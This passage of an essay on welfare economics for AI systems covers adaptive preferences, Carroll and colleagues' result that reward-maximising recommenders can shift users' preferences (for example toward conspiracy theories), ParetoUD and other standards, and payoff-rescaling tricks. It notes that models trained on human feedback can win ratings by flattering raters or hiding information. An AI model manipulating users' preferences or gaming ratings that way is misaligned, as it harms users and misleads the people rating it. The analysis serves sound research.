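Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from the environment, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the user falls three times as far behind as without an assistant. The lag shrinks if the assistant updates faster, which is why Tomašev and colleagues favour adaptive systems over ones that hold users to their old values.

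The model counts this lag as a loss because it defines utility by how well a person's values fit the environment. That is a strong assumption, since some environments deserve resistance. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they make no ethical recommendation.

### Current payoffs and the incentive to change them

The current payoffs are those of the people who live with the outcome. Once both agents have adapted to Y, neither wants X back, and it would be odd to impose X for the sake of preferences that nobody holds any more. Von Weizsäcker argues that much economic progress depends on such changes in preferences. A majority might vote against a new product, but the same people may be glad of it once an entrepreneur has introduced it anyway.

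The classic objection comes from Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Jon Elster points out that the fox, by his own preferences, loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they're sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Similarly, if the two agents value X at 2 because they have given up hope of getting it, their low valuation is a poor reason to withhold it.

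Counting agents' current payoffs also creates an incentive to change them. Suppose a system chooses between X and Y to maximise the agents' payoffs as they experience them, and the agents take one round to adapt to Y. X yields a total of 10 in every round. Y yields 6 in the first round and 12 in each later one. Both options total 30 after three rounds, and Y is ahead from the fourth. A system that plans at least four rounds ahead will therefore move the agents to Y, even though they object at the time.

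Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a person can have two reward functions, and can get more reward on average after a one-way change from the first to the second, a system that maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. In Bob's case, the first exposure to conspiracy theories lowers his reward by 100 and each later one raises it by 100, so the total change in reward is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at that moment.

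A short planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, though one that plans further ahead may not.

The incentive is stronger if people judge the whole experience at the end. The agents would then value Y at 6 even for the first round, so moving them would bring an immediate gain. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models from human feedback, in which people rate responses after reading them. A model can get a high rating by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

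### Improvement by both sets of payoffs

A cautious designer could make only changes that are improvements under both the old payoffs and the new ones. Carroll and colleagues propose such a rule, called *ParetoUD*. A policy qualifies if, under every reward function the person could come to have, it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on.

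The rule allows influence that everyone would welcome, such as good teaching, and it never makes the person worse off by any of their possible preferences. But what it allows depends on what would happen if the system did nothing. The rule forbids moving agents from X to Y if they would otherwise stay at X, because their original payoffs would fall, and it also forbids moving them back if they have already adapted to Y and would otherwise stay there. In Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing.

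Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change that person. One limit restricts conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another restricts how much the person would regret the whole path, judged by their preferences at the end.

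Both X and Y are acceptable under the second limit, because agents are content with X if they stay there and with Y once they adapt to it. Someone whom a system had thoroughly manipulated might also have no regrets, so the proposal needs its further limits on manipulation. Someone must also decide how much conflict or regret to tolerate. The proposal therefore gives a designer more room to act than ParetoUD does, but only by bringing back the judgements that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

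Another compromise is to weigh the two sets of payoffs against each other. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. If the original payoffs get weight *p* and the adapted ones get 1 − *p*, then for each agent

- X scores 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*
- Y scores 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*

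X is better only if *p* is more than 2/3. Weighting the two sets of payoffs always produces a ranking, but it requires a common scale for them and a reason for choosing the weights.

Von Weizsäcker avoids both requirements by asking whether the agents could get from one outcome to the other in steps that they approve of at the time. Suppose there is a third arrangement, M, which each agent values at 6 before adapting, compared with 5 for X and 3 for Y. After adapting to M, each values M at 6 and Y at 7, so they would move on to Y. After adapting to Y, they value Y at 6 and M at 4, so they wouldn't go back. By this test, Y is better than X because the agents would accept each step of the path through M, even though they would refuse to move directly from X to Y.

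The idea works only if such paths never lead back to where they started. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, connects this to a kind of conservatism, in which people value what they are used to more than they would if they were used to something else. In the later paper he proves that conservative preferences rule out circular paths under certain conditions, such as that people always want more of every good and that their preferences vary smoothly.

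One of von Weizsäcker's examples shows why the conditions matter. A person used to option A prefers B, a person used to B prefers C, and a person used to C prefers A. After each move, the person still prefers the new option to the one just left, so the preferences are conservative. Yet three moves, each approved by the person, lead back to A. Von Weizsäcker notes that his 2005 proof doesn't extend to goods that come only in whole units. Many software agents choose from a short list of actions, so a series of changes they approve may bring no progress.

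An improving path can lead to a bad outcome even if it never circles back. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather follow such a path than stay where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. A recommender system could similarly lead users in small steps to material they would have rejected at the start.

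Vanberg also warns that the standard could justify coercion. If Y is truly better than X, a planner might force the agents to move directly to Y, even though they would accept only the gradual route. He describes an alternative, which is to let people choose for themselves so that nobody has to establish which outcome is truly better. This is attractive when one person's choice affects only that person, but it gives a designer no guidance when a system must choose for many people at once or shapes the preferences behind their choices.

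### Correcting for error, manipulation and malice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start from choices instead of payoffs. They treat one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The two agents choose X before adapting and Y afterwards, so this rule doesn't rank the outcomes.

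Bernheim and Rangel then narrow the gap by leaving out choices that rest on a mistake. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Their stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit. The evidence of a mistake has to come from outside the choice itself, for example from how people perceive and remember their options. If such evidence showed that the agents had misunderstood X when they turned it down, an analyst could ignore that choice and rank X above Y.

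Elster suggests a different kind of evidence. If people have tried both town and country life and learned which suits them, moving them again shouldn't change their preference. If they prefer whichever one they live in, they have only got used to it. One could therefore return the two agents to X for a while, and if they still preferred Y, this would be a sign that they had learned something.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. If people's answers change because they have thought about the question more carefully, a system should follow the later ones. It should perhaps ignore some other changes, so a developer first has to find out why the answers changed.

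Payoffs alone don't show why they changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob seems objectionable because it involves conspiracy theories, but that it can seem desirable if the same numbers come with a different story. Likewise, payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 6 could describe people who learned to enjoy a healthier diet or people who resigned themselves to a worse job.

In an essay in the same volume as Elster's, the economist John Harsanyi replaced people's actual preferences with what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, even if they survived this correction. He argued that a utilitarian satisfies other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping that person to hurt another.

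The exclusion can reverse a judgement about welfare. When one of the envious agents in the Harvest game ate an apple, the group's altered rewards fell, but would have risen without the envy.

Yew-Kwang Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should also ignore altruism that doesn't affect the altruist's own happiness. This would prevent the double counting in Anna and Ben's prisoner's dilemma. When people are mistaken, he thinks it uncontroversial that their informed preferences or welfare should sometimes override their actual preferences, and he cites the wide support for adding fluoride to water and banning hard drugs.

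These corrections give a lot of power to whoever makes them. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) argues that excluding decisions people make rashly or in strong excitement makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. An AI company that decided which of its users' preferences were mistaken would have the same power, and might profit from how it used that power. Corrections are easier to defend when the evidence for them comes from someone with no stake in the answer.

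### Outcomes measured without payoffs

The fifth standard sets payoffs aside and looks at how people live. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen didn't conclude that the widows were healthier, because they were a deprived group, and people who expect little may not complain about poor health. A medical examination would have been a better guide to their health than their answers.

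*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this concern to AI systems that shape the preferences they observe. An assistant could follow a person's stated goal while gradually making that goal harder to reconsider. The paper's standard is therefore whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their goals, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. By this standard, it would count against Y if the agents could no longer leave it, even if they were happy there.

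It is hard to decide what to measure and how much each item should count. For example, a monk who chooses to give up his income doesn't need help escaping poverty. An outcome that is easy to measure can also replace the one that matters, as happened when grid operators paid for measured savings instead of true ones.

Researchers who study cooperation face this choice too, because they often judge an incentive by how many agents cooperate or how little it costs. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) compares these criteria with social welfare, defined as the population's total payoff minus what an institution spends on rewards. In its simulations, 10,000 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, and the institution rewarded cooperators who had few cooperating neighbours. A reward of about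 2.6 per cooperator got at least 90% of the agents to cooperate at the lowest cost. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 3.0, which cost the institution more.

Higher spending didn't count against welfare here because the rewards were transfers, but an institution that minimises its spending treats those transfers as a loss. The criteria don't always conflict. In a numerical example where every agent could meet every other and rewards were transfers, Nguyen and colleagues found that a single reward could be best for both welfare and cooperation, and also locally the cheapest, if agents were quick enough to copy successful strategies.

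The conflict is sharper when some of the institution's money is lost before it reaches the cooperators. In that example, cooperating costs an agent 0.6 and gives another agent 1.2, a net gain of 0.6. If only 40% of the money arrives, the institution must spend 1.5 per cooperator in a large population to cover the cost of 0.6, and 0.9 is lost. Welfare is then 0.3 per agent lower when everyone cooperates than when nobody does. In this example, buying cooperation raises welfare only if more than half of the money arrives.

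### Rescaling a payoff to gain weight

Even when everyone agrees on whose payoffs count, an agent may be able to change which option has the highest total by rescaling its own payoffs. Lena and Milo must choose between two plans. Plan P gives Lena 6 and Milo 2, and plan Q gives Lena 4 and Milo 5. If they choose neither, both get 0. Q has the higher total, 9 to 8. If Lena multiplies all her payoffs by ten, P has the higher total, 62 to 45. One of Shah and Marden's players gained extra weight in a similar way.

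One defence is to rescale every agent's payoffs so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. P then scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and Q scores 0.67 + 1 = 1.67. Lena no longer gains by multiplying her payoffs by ten, but she can still gain by changing her worst or best payoff. If she claims that choosing neither plan, her worst option, is worth 3 to her instead of 0, Q is only a third of the way from her worst payoff to her best. P then scores higher, at 1.40 to Q's 1.33, although its true total is lower.

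Rescaling has another drawback even if everyone is honest. It gives an agent choosing between two nearly identical lunches as much weight as an agent whose job is at stake.

Another defence is to multiply the agents' gains over a fallback point, as John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. With a fallback of 0 for both, Q wins by 4 × 5 = 20 to 6 × 2 = 12. If Lena multiplies her payoffs by ten, both products are ten times as large, so Q still wins. But the claim that worked against the 0-to-1 scale also works against this method. If Lena's fallback is 3, her gains are 3 from P and 1 from Q, so P wins by 3 × 2 = 6 to 1 × 5 = 5.

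Lena might even make the claim true, for example by finding another partner who offers her 3. A better alternative can reasonably strengthen her position in a negotiation, but it is harder to justify letting it change a measure of welfare, because neither plan has become better or worse for anyone.

The product also depends on whether one multiplies each day's payoffs or their averages over time. Suppose Lena and Milo take turns, so that one gets 10 and the other 0 each day. The product is 0 on every day, but each averages 5, and the product of the averages is 25. If they instead got 4 each every day, both methods would give 16. Taking turns therefore scores higher than the even split only when the averages are multiplied. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same distinction for commuters, some of whom must be on time every day, while others only need to be on time for most of the month.

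Another option in markets is to cap each agent's value at what it can pay. *Liquid welfare*, which Shahar Dobzinski and Renato Paes Leme introduced in 2014, counts each bidder's value or budget, whichever is smaller. Suppose one advertiser values a slot at 100 but has a budget of 10, and another values it at 30 and has a budget of 50. Giving the slot to the first advertiser maximizes total value, but giving it to the second maximizes liquid welfare, which is then 30 instead of 10. If the first advertiser declared a value of 1,000, it would still count as 10.

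Liquid welfare suits automated bidders that don't maximise profit. An advertiser may set its bidding program to get as many sales as possible within a budget, or at no more than a certain average cost. Spending within the limit doesn't count against the program's objective, so the program doesn't maximise value minus payment. Liquid welfare measures the most that each advertiser would be willing and able to pay under its own instructions.

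Liquid welfare gives rich bidders more weight. This may be tolerable when companies compete for advertising slots, but it would be a bad way to allocate medical appointments. Liquid welfare also treats declared limits as true. If an advertiser understates its budget and still wins the same slot at a lower price, measured liquid welfare can fall even though the advertiser's true payoff rises.
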